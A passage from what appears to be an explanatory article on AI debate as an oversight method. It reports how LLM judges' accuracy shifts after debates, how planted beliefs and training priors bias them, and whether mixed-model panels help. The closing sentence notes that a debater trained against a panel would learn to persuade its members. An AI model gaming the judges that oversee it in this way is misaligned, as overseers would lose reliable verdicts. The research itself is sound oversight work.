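| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
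| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4b | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4b were statistically significant. Gemma, a small model, ended up slightly worse than a coin toss, which shows that hearing both sides can lower a weak judge's accuracy. The table doesn't prove that AI models are worse than humans at learning from a debate, because the other models had much less room to improve than the human judges, who started at 41%.

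In another version, Carro and colleagues put either a true or a false belief about the general topic in the judge's instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 tended to move further toward that belief after the debate. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected some of its errors when given a false belief, rising from 4% to 20%, but four-fifths of its verdicts were still wrong after it had read the case for the right answer.

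An instruction to set a belief aside seems harder to follow than an instruction to hold one, which these judges followed very closely. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues asked AI models to rate persuasive arguments from a collection of 27,756 that took different sides on each issue. The models rated claims higher when they matched beliefs acquired in training. Even when told to judge only the rhetoric, the models could rate a bare assertion they agreed with above a well-made argument for the other side.

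An AI judge that tries to ignore Alice's persuasive language has to work out what it would have concluded without that language, much like the people who tried to correct for a default on a medical form. Developers could help by having another model rewrite both speeches in plain language, though the rewriting might introduce errors or favor one side.

Another option is to use several judges. Carro and colleagues found no significant gain from voting among AI judges built from the same model, perhaps because they share the same weaknesses. Discussing the debate improved panels of seven judges drawn from different models from 58% to 64%, while panels built from one model slipped from 51% to 48%. If a tactic works on one model family but not another, a mixed panel might catch it without any warning. But none of these panels was tested against planted tactics, and a debater that trains against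 a mixed panel would learn to look for whatever persuades most of its members.
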